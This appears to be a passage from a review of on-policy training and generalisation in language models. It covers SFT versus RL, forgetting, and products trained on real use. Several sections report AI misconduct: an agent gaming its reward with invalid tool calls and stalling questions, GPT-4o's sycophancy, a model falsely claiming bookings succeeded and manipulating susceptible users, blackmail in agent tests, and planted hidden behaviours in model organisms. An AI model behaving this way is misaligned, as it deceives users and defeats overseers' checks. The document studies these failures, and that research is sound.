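As in other comparisons of RLHF with DPO, the methods differ in their loss and use of preference labels as well as in the source of the answers. Karouzos and colleagues did not run DPO on fresh samples, so we can't tell from their results how much of any difference comes from on-policy data.

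### Why data from the new domain mattered more

Adding human-written news summaries to the SFT data raised Llama's news score from 36.1% to 57.3%, without preference training. That is about as much as PPO, GRPO or DPO achieved with preferences about Reddit summaries.

The largest gains came from pseudo-labelling, in which a larger "teacher" model answers prompts from the target domain and the researchers label its answers as better than the original human ones. To test whether the gains came from the quality of the answers or from their domain, Karouzos and colleagues also had the teacher summarise Reddit posts. DPO on those summaries scored 62.9% on news, 4.8 points more than DPO on the original Reddit data. DPO on the teacher's news summaries scored another 15.6 points higher, so about three quarters of the gain came from the domain. Training on a tenth of the teacher's news summaries worked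 about as well as training on all of them.

More sampling on Reddit prompts can show which Reddit summaries the policy tends to write badly. But it adds no information about what readers want from a news summary, so it can't replace data on news summaries.

The safety test shows even more clearly that the data mattered more than the method. When Llama was trained with GRPO on the original cybercrime data, its answers passed a moderation filter for 43.9% of cybercrime requests and 39.5% of requests about violence. When SFT and the reward model used the teacher's answers about violence instead, the rates after GRPO were 99.8% and 95.6%. The cybercrime score rose about as much as the violence score even though the new data weren't about cybercrime, so matching the domain wasn't the main source of the gain. The original data probably did worse because its labels only mark which of two answers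 is safer, so the preferred answer may still be harmful.

The win rates for pseudo-labelling may overstate how much it improves summaries. The judge compared each summary with a human reference, and such references had been labelled as the worse answer in the training pairs. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning a style that language-model judges prefer to human writing.

A judge can also miss a model's failure to adapt to a new domain. Models trained on engineering questions seemed to do equally well on cooking questions. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, one of these models gave a long account of fat, smoke and oven fires. The standard judge treated such answers as helpful. Under a judge that also considered whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rate of DPO trained on engineering data was 3.8 points lower, and that of DPO trained on the teacher's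 cooking answers was 3.5 points higher.

Pseudo-labelling made summaries much more alike. On a measure where 0 means that all summaries of an article have the same meaning, Llama scored 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO on Reddit. With the teacher's news summaries, the offline preference methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, compared with 0.22 for PPO and 0.25 for GRPO. About 10% of summaries from a model trained with pseudo-labels followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of human summaries. The judge scored one summary at a time, so it couldn't detect the repetition, just as the judges in Raychev and colleagues' experiment missed identical story openings.

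Sampling from the policy therefore preserved some variety that offline training on the teacher's answers removed. This is compatible with Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF reduces variety, because they compared RLHF with SFT on human-written summaries.

### Whether SFT memorises and RL generalises

The other studies in this section compare SFT with reinforcement learning that uses verifiable rewards instead of preferences. A program checks each answer, and its checks stay accurate on unfamiliar answers, so reinforcement learning may do better in these studies than RLHF would.

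In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 Vision 11B on two tasks. In a card game, the model had to make 24 from the values of four cards. In a navigation task, it followed directions through real streets. The researchers changed one feature of each task between training and testing. After initial SFT, they continued training using either PPO or more SFT, with equal compute for each.

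| Change at test time | Before | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, queen and king count as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Turns are "left" and "right" instead of compass directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Pictures show red cards instead of black ones | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Streets are in other cities instead of New York | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

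The model received only text in the first two tests and images in the last two. The second row shows the share of correct steps. In every test, PPO improved performance, while SFT reduced it even though the prompt stated the new rule.

PPO's success depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the base model wrote rambling answers from which the program couldn't extract a result to reward. After too much SFT, PPO couldn't restore performance under the new rule. When the model could revise its answer up to ten times with feedback from the checker, its score on the card game with new values rose by 6.0 points, compared with 0.5 points when it had only one attempt. The feedback addressed the model's own mistakes, so this experiment combines on-policy training with practice at correction.

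### Repairing SFT with varied prompts

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced SFT's failure and found a simple explanation. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. During training, the Sokoban instructions always called the four moves up, down, left and right. At test time, they used numbers, letters or symbols instead. A Qwen2.5 7B model trained on answers alone solved 98% of ordinary puzzles but none with the new names.

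The model could still play the game. Lin, Sang and colleagues gave it instructions with numbered moves but had the program accept only the old words. The model succeeded 93% of the time because it kept using the words from training instead of the numbers in its instructions. Before they had much SFT, the models usually followed the new instructions, but they lost this ability as training went on.

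The remedy was to replace the names of the moves with random words in each training example, so that the model had to read the instructions. Adding written reasoning to the examples helped with harder puzzles.

| Training of Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary puzzles | Numbered moves | Larger grid with two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 9% |
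| SFT with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 28% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 10% |

This is evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorise, but the comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven. The examples with reasoning came from a Qwen3 8B model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning on each task, and the researchers kept only its correct answers. They also chose the best version of each model by its average score on these tests. They did not test whether varied prompts also help reinforcement learning.

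If "up" always means up during training, a model that reads the instructions and one that ignores them get the same reward, so the reward does not favor following instructions. Researchers who deliberately build models to fail outside training exploit the same lack of evidence about what a model has learned. Reinforcement learning more likely did better in this experiment because it changes the model less and leaves existing habits intact.

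### More answers for SFT

An SFT dataset often has one answer to each prompt, while reinforcement learning samples many. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this difference explains SFT's weaker generalisation. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning benchmarks. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the model's average score on these benchmarks from 33.8 to 43.8.

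They then trained the original model with SFT on answers from either the GRPO-trained model or the stronger Qwen3 14B. With one correct answer per problem, both SFT models did worse than GRPO on the twelve benchmarks. The GRPO-trained model's answers worked better than Qwen3 14B's, which fits the earlier evidence on answer shift. A mixture with 70% of the answers from the GRPO-trained model worked better than either source alone.

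The number of answers made a larger difference. GRPO had sampled eight answers to each problem at a time, for a total of about 138,000, of which about 39,000 were correct. Hou and colleagues found that SFT came close to GRPO when trained on about 39,000 answers, and generalised about as well when trained on about 138,000. At the larger size, SFT on a mixture of 90% answers from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3 14B did better than GRPO.

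Hou and colleagues suggest that imitating wrong answers helped because many contain useful steps before the mistake. They also had a language model label the solution methods in the data and found 138, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used these methods more often and solved more problems with them on the other benchmarks.

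However, producing most of the answers in the best mixture required a complete run of reinforcement learning. As in Zhang, Gai and colleagues' experiments with realizable experts, SFT could copy what on-policy training had already found. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* therefore gives a reason to doubt that imitation itself prevents generalisation, but no reason to doubt that sampling from the model is useful for creating the data.

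Part of the gap may also come from the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the GRPO-trained model scored 45.7% and the one trained on a single Qwen3 14B answer per problem scored 1.1%. Random guessing would give about 10%, so the second model probably often failed to give its choice in a form the test could score. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the gap as a data problem, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it in models that process images and text.

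### Keeping abilities the model already had

Training on one task can damage skills that the training doesn't exercise, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Users still send prompts that need those skills, so forgetting makes prompt shift more harmful.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare SFT and GRPO at the same level of success on the new task. GRPO left the old abilities almost unchanged, while SFT weakened them as it improved performance on the new task. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, so such a penalty can't explain the difference.

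Shenfeld and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, predicted forgetting. To study this with less compute, they trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. The network output a digit, which counted as correct if it was even when the handwritten digit was even, or odd when it was odd. They then measured how much of its ability to recognise clothes the network had lost. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in this experiment and 71% in their experiments with language models.

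Suppose the original network, given a picture of a 4, outputs "4" 50% of the time, "8" 10% of the time and some odd digit 40% of the time. Discarding the odd answers, which are incorrect, and rescaling the rest gives "4" 83% and "8" 17%. The reverse KL from the original network is then log(1/0.6), or 0.51, the minimum for any distribution that is always correct. Training on an SFT dataset that labels every such picture "8" also makes the network always correct, but the KL is log(1/0.1), or 2.30.

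Under simplifying assumptions, Shenfeld and colleagues proved that reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the always-correct policy closest to the original model. The theorem measures closeness by reverse KL, while their best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence averaged over the original model's answers. Reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well in the digit experiment, explaining 93% of the variation.

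SFT can also stay close to the original model with well-chosen labels. When Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the closest correct labels for the digit task and used them for SFT, the network forgot less than with reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's balance between learning and forgetting. On this account, on-policy sampling is a convenient way to find a solution close to the original model, and other ways should work too.

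*RL's Razor* also tested whether GRPO forgets less than SFT because it lowers the probability of wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a method that sampled from the policy and reinforced only correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO. SimPO, an offline relative of DPO that also lowers the probability of wrong answers, behaved like SFT. SimPO is the closest the paper comes to testing a preference method, although its pairs were based on correctness, not human judgements.

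### An example with two peaks

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) explains why KL-penalised reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than SFT. Researchers usually expect it to cause more, because it corresponds to minimising reverse KL, which lets a policy concentrate on one kind of good answer and abandon the others. SFT corresponds to minimising forward KL, which averages over the target's answers.

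One study represented a model's answers as points on a line. The ideal policy had two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the trained policy could have only one peak, it had to leave the old peak to reach the new one. By the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, it had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old peak under forward KL and 0.70 under reverse KL. As expected, the policy trained with forward KL forgot less, because its single peak stretched across both the old and new peaks.

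Language models can represent many kinds of answer at once, so the researchers then used a policy with two peaks, one of which already matched the old knowledge. For the same gain, forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap with old knowledge, while reverse KL lost almost none.

Suppose the policy has an old peak at 0 and a second peak at 6, and the new task requires a peak at 9, all with a standard deviation of 1. Both kinds of training pull the second peak towards 9, but they affect its width differently. SFT trains on examples around 9, whose average squared distance from 6 is 10. While the peak is still at 6, a standard deviation of √10, or about 3.2, fits those examples best, so SFT widens the peak. None of the examples come from the old peak, so SFT can also improve the fit by moving probability away from it.

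Reinforcement learning samples from the policy. Samples from the old peak already match the ideal policy, so there is little pressure to change that peak. Among samples from the second peak, those nearer 9 do better, which moves the peak to the right. Before it moves, its best standard deviation under reverse KL is still 1, so there is no pressure to widen it. This assumes that the policy already has a separate peak close enough to the new task to be useful.

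### Which part of reinforcement learning prevents forgetting

Chen, Razin and colleagues also trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown arithmetic game, and measured the average change on other tasks, including safety tests. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's change on the trained task, then its average change on the others, in percentage points.

| Trained task | SFT on answers from Llama 3.3 70B | REINFORCE | GRPO |
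|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | +25.2 / −27.8 | +17.8 / −7.7 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 / −38.5 | +8.6 / +0.1 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +7.5 / +0.8 | +60.4 / +0.5 |

REINFORCE is a simpler algorithm than GRPO and doesn't compare each reward with the group average. It learned less than GRPO but still forgot little, so old abilities don't depend on that comparison for protection. Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Chen, Razin and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main reason the models forget little.

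The training answers had to come from a fairly recent version of the model. SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model then performed worse on the new task. When the researchers sampled new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, SFT matched the performance of SFT on the larger model's answers and caused little or no forgetting.

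The failure of training on answers sampled only once is hard to reconcile with the simplest reading of *RL's Razor*. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, the starting model's correct answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to that model, so a model that learned this distribution exactly should forget little. Repeated training on a limited sample may make the model copy those particular answers instead of learning the distribution. Chen, Razin and colleagues also report that KL from the starting model does not always predict forgetting in their experiments.

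Offline DPO on the starting model's samples follows a similar schedule. If the result carries over, generating new answers between passes should protect old abilities as well as improve performance on the training task. But these experiments used verifiable rewards, and Chen, Razin and colleagues cite earlier reports of an "alignment tax", in which models lost other abilities during RLHF.

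## Evidence from deployed systems trained on real use

A company with a running product can reduce prompt shift directly by training on its customers' prompts, and sometimes on their reactions to the answers.

Companies' reports on such training describe real use but are hard to interpret. Many rely on A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users either the old model or the new one. This rules out changes in the users as an explanation, but Zhao and colleagues note that recent systems combine many stages of training, so the two models usually differ in several ways. None of the live tests described here changed only the source of the training answers. Companies also choose what to publish. Lambert describes the leading research as often hidden within large technology companies, and a firm has little reason to report a failed update unless its users have already noticed.

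### Customers' prompts in InstructGPT

OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts from its customers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that hired labellers had to write the first prompts because customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions. OpenAI then offered an early InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, in the Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Customers' prompts there became the main source of training prompts, and the reinforcement learning stage used only those. OpenAI took at most 200 prompts from each customer and none from finished products built on its models, so the prompts came from people experimenting.

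The test prompts came from customers who had contributed nothing to training but used the same web page as those who had, so the shift in prompts was mild. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The results were similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, most of which weren't phrased as instructions.

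Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. On customers' prompts, the FLAN model beat the SFT model in only 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model in 26.8%, although the SFT model learned from far fewer examples. All three models learned by imitation, so reinforcement learning can't explain the difference. One likely reason is that the public datasets' prompts differed from customers' prompts. Classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. But the demonstrations also differed from the public datasets' answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of prompt shift.

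InstructGPT beat the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model in 73.4% of comparisons. Training on its own answers may have contributed to this, but so may the labellers' rankings, which were added at the same stage.

Customers' prompts also depend on which model is available. Customers began sending many instructions only once they had a model that followed them, and Ouyang and colleagues warn that prompts written for InstructGPT probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. Each new model can therefore change the prompts the next one receives.

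### Repeated rounds at Meta

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of SFT and DPO. In each round, annotators talked to recent models and compared two answers at every turn, usually from two different models. Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the answers would be closer to what the model being trained would produce. This fits the experimental evidence that a reward model benefits from both old and new mistakes, while a policy learns best from fairly recent answers.

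Meta also tried PPO, but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Like other comparisons of RLHF with DPO, this one doesn't isolate the effect of fresher answers. Llama 3's annotators wrote the prompts, making them more complex as the model improved. The rounds reduced answer shift but left a gap between annotators' and users' prompts.

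The largest Llama 3 model didn't improve, and sometimes got worse, when Meta trained it on programs it had written itself. Meta then ran the programs, asked the model to repair those that failed, and trained it only on conversations that passed every check. Sampling from the model was useful here only when Meta could tell good programs from bad ones.

Meta later also took prompts from users for the chat characters that people can create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 versions of the underlying model. After each release, the team sampled recent conversations, limiting any one character to 3% of the data so that popular characters wouldn't dominate. Annotators compared possible replies, and the team trained new reward models and then a new chat model. For each version, they also rebuilt part of the SFT data by sampling replies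 to recent users and keeping the best, which they describe as approximating on-policy training.

Meta released eight of these versions to the public and tested each for seven days. Seven of them increased the breadth of users' engagement, by up to 8.8%, and its depth, by up to 19.4%. This is good evidence that the process as a whole worked by Meta's own measure. The tests can't show how much the fresh answers contributed, because each version also had new prompts, labels and reward models. Engagement is also an imperfect measure of quality, since people may spend longer with a chatbot that isn't good for them.

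Nie and colleagues considered using users' reactions as the main reward but kept annotators' comparisons because they found the reactions too noisy, even after extensive filtering. They used predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up only to help select SFT examples.

### A live test of rewarding users' reactions

Another team at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), did train on users' reactions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to a reply with a heart. They combined its score with rewards for helpfulness and safety, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to the heart score. Their live test of these versions is one of the few that changed a single part of the training.

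| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Users give hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, so the increases amount to about 97 and 280 extra hearts per million replies. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 7 to 187. The average helpfulness score fell by 4% with the smaller weight and by 16% with the larger one.

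The model's replies included more goodbyes because people tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. With the largest weight, its replies sometimes included "bye" turn after turn while the user was still typing. In the training data, a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to receive a heart. If that was also true in the live test, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Most of the increase probably came from other changes, such as a more cheerful tone.

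Across ten earlier chat models, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. Those models hadn't trained on its scores, so the correlation couldn't show which of its errors a model would learn to exploit. All three versions in the new test learned from their own sampled replies, so the test isolates the effect of the reward, not of on-policy data.

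### Updates every few hours at Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor, cut the time between collecting answers and training on them to a few hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trained the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and users accepted its suggestions by pressing Tab.

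In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depended on the size of the suggestion and whether it led to more suggestions.

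Cursor used a policy-gradient method, which needs samples from the current policy. The company therefore released each new version to users, collected their responses and took the next training step, all within 1.5 to 2 hours. This narrows all three gaps because the model writes the suggestions, while users supply the current code and the feedback.

According to Cursor, the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, if they had previously accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. The model therefore improved mainly by withholding suggestions that users would have rejected.

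Cursor later applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Composer had trained mainly in simulated coding environments, and that the user was the hardest part to simulate. Simulating the computer is easier but still takes care. Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake.

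Training on real sessions avoids both problems. Each training cycle took about five hours and included a check against Cursor's benchmarks before release. Cursor wanted nearly on-policy data because the rewards were noisy and older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. In A/B tests, Composer's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The gains are modest, and Cursor doesn't give confidence intervals. The tests compare Composer before and after live training, so they don't show whether training on older answers would have worked as well.

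Composer also learned to exploit the reward. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent has a 30% chance of success. Attempting the task has an expected reward of −0.4, whereas a discarded example incurs no penalty. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

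Composer later began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that real users make such gaming harder to hide, because they are trying to get work done and will object. Whether this holds depends on how the company turns users' behaviour into a reward. In both cases the reward left out something users would have minded, and fresh data from the current policy helped the agent find that omission.

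### The GPT-4o update

Sometimes users don't object to a model's bad behavior. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI first attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and, among other things, changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the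 problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

In OpenAI's tests, the update generally scored well on fixed sets of test prompts, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

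The A/B test was a weak check on the new reward because both relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. OpenAI's description suggests that the training was already on-policy, but neither that nor feedback from real users prevented the failure, because the reward partly measured the wrong thing. It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings, since OpenAI changed several things together and doesn't report removing them one at a time.

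### Simulated users who reward manipulation

A simulation had produced a more extreme version of this problem a few months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In each round, the current model held new conversations, and another language model rated them as a user might. The researchers then used KTO to train the first model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

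In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket for a user, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when they heard about the error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The retailer's false refund is the same problem. In other settings, the model learned to agree with extreme political views and to encourage drug use. The starting model already had safety training and rarely did most of these things, but the harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

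Williams and colleagues then simulated a therapy setting in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when these were just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them. This strategy earns the highest average reward because different kinds of user reward different answers, and the model can tell from the prompt which kind it is talking to.

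Such behaviour is hard to find with ordinary tests. If susceptible users make up 2% of the total, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has about a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. At that proportion, the trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests use different prompts, which may lack the cues that trigger the behaviour, so prompt shift affects evaluation as well as training.

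Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

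The simulation shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it would happen in practice. Williams and colleagues chose settings where they expected problems and used language models to supply all the ratings. They didn't test it on real users because that would have been expensive and possibly unethical. The GPT-4o update is some evidence for their concern from a real product, but OpenAI didn't say in its accounts whether the model's flattery was aimed at particular users.

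### Training on production-like prompts

Developers can use realistic prompts without letting users set the reward. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on a sycophancy score calculated from the model's answers to conversations that resembled real use. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the main GPT-5 chat model scored 0.052 on a fixed test of sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o, a drop of 64%. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. The improvement carried over to live use, although GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

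OpenAI also gave GPT-5's reasoning model tasks it couldn't complete, such as questions about a missing image or tasks with a broken search tool, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

| Test | OpenAI o3 | GPT-5 reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive answers, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers, missing images | 87% | 9% |
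| Unanswerable questions it correctly declined | 44% | 53% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. The last, from the outside benchmark AbstentionBench, shows a much smaller improvement. That test uses a different measure, so the comparison is rough, but the difference suggests that training on a realistic situation helps most in that situation.

When Anthropic tested its Claude 4 models as agents, some responded to simulated workplace conflicts with blackmail. Anthropic concluded that a gap in its safety training was largely responsible, after also considering whether training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour. The vast majority of its alignment data at the time was ordinary chat-based RLHF data, with no examples of agents using tools. The effects of RLHF on conversations had not reliably carried over to this new kind of task.

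The Jerusalem Post reports that, after changes to the training data and methods, Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards got perfect scores on these tests. But when Anthropic explored a wider range of simulated deployments, it found other concerning behaviour. A perfect score on known scenarios is therefore weak evidence about situations that developers haven't thought of.

There is also evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the training scenarios. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded traits like honesty in realistic scenarios from fields such as health and education. According to The Decoder, these scenarios made up a small share of the reinforcement learning data, yet the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. The gains extended to fields the scenarios didn't cover and persisted under adversarial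 pressure. This is more encouraging about prompt shift than Anthropic's experience, perhaps because the scenarios were varied and targeted general traits. But the study concerns which scenarios and rewards to use, and doesn't show that learning from the model's own answers caused the spread.

Real conversations can also serve as a test. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (2026), Sheahan argues that some failures appear only under the full range of real use, and uses reasoning models to search users' responses for signs of them. This method uses people's reactions to find mistakes without rewarding the model for pleasing users.

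OpenAI looks for such failures before release with a method it calls Deployment Simulation. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write a replacement. It uses the rate of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can then check that forecast against real traffic. The prompts are real but, as with the maths tutor's logs, the new model didn't write the earlier replies in each conversation.

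## Experiments with models built to behave differently outside training

Suppose the retailer's assistant answers delivery questions well but would deny any fault if a customer asked about a recalled kettle. If it trains only on its own answers to delivery questions, it never writes the denial, so no judge can penalize it. Ordinary tests on unfamiliar prompts would reveal the problem only if someone thought to ask about recalls.

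Some researchers build a known fault into a model and watch what further training does to it. They call these models "model organisms", by analogy with the species that biologists study in place of humans.

### Training as a choice between policies

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, treat a model as a mixture of several complete ways of behaving:

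π_w(y | x) = w₁ · π₁(y | x) + w₂ · π₂(y | x) + … + w_N · π_N(y | x)

Each component is a policy that may act differently on different kinds of prompt, and the weights add up to 1. Reinforcement learning might change only the weights. Barzdukas and colleagues call this policy selection.

In their idealised version, each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ), and training changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − R̄)

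where rᵢ is the component's average reward on the training prompts and R̄ is the average for the whole mixture. They proved that any component earning less than the best one eventually disappears. If several components tie for best, those that started with more weight gain on the others. Behaviour on other prompts doesn't enter the formula at all.

Suppose the retailer's assistant mixes three policies. An honest policy, with a weight of 30%, handles both deliveries and recalls well. A selective policy, with 50%, handles deliveries just as well but lies about recalls. A careless policy, with 20%, is bad at both. Training on delivery questions reduces the careless policy's weight. By the time it reaches 1%, the selective policy has risen to about 78% and the honest one has fallen to 21%. The assistant has become better at deliveries but less honest about recalls, even though the honest policy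 received the highest possible reward throughout.

To produce such a mixture in a real model, Barzdukas and colleagues used Gemma 3 1B Instruct and multiple-choice questions from the ARC-Easy benchmark. Each question appeared under two headings, "Distribution: A" and "Distribution: B". They wrote answers for two invented policies, Alice and Bob, and each answer begins by naming its policy. Alice answers correctly under A and refuses under B, while Bob does the opposite. After SFT on equal numbers of answers from both, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

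They then ran reinforcement learning on 480 questions, all labelled A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under A and fell from 0.40 to zero under B, although the questions were identical. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The model could still answer the same questions under the other label, so it hadn't forgotten the material.

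The result held in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and when the two kinds of prompt came from different question sets instead of carrying labels. In another version, the policies differed in whether they reasoned in English or Chinese. Training on prompts with one label again damaged performance on prompts with the other, though the model still occasionally answered those correctly.

Reinforcement learning sampled every answer from the current model in these experiments, so there was no answer shift or prefix shift. Sampling exposed Bob's refusals under A. But Bob was also the only policy that answered questions under B, so removing those refusals worsened a fault that sampling hadn't exposed, the model's failure to answer under B. In earlier "sleeper agent" experiments, by contrast, a hidden behaviour merely survived training that never included its trigger. Barzdukas and colleagues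 didn't compare reinforcement learning with offline training, but their argument applies to both, because preference pairs for A prompts contain no information about B prompts either.

The next experiment used six labels, A to F, and twenty policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the other three. Training covered A, D and F. One policy answered under all three of these, nine under two, nine under one, and one under none, so reward clearly separated the policies. The model settled on the policy that answered under all three, reaching about 60% accuracy there and zero under B, C and E. Training on several tasks therefore didn't prevent refusals on the tasks left out.

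### What a built-in failure can prove

These models are counterexamples to the claim that rewarding a model's own answers to some questions must improve, or at least preserve, its answers to the same questions in another setting. But they can't show how often the failure occurs in models that nobody designed to fail.

The design made the failure likely because SFT had tied refusals to the labels and no policy in the mixture answered every question. Ordinary models often have a policy that works across settings. Before this training, the Gemma model got 65.1% of the questions right. When Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained models with PPO on card games and navigation, without building in a failure, performance improved even when the rules changed. But having a good general policy doesn't guarantee success, as the honest policy in the recall example shows. The policy also has to start with enough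 weight or receive more reward than the other policies on the training prompts.

Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are small and artificial. They could relax the explicit labels, the stated names and the single question set one at a time, but had difficulty relaxing all three together. They don't claim that natural failures have the same internal mechanism.

Researchers can also test remedies on model organisms, though a failed remedy is more informative than a successful one. Developers have reason to distrust a method that can't remove a fault researchers planted themselves and know how to find. If the method does remove the fault, it may have worked because a short round of SFT had created only a shallow habit.

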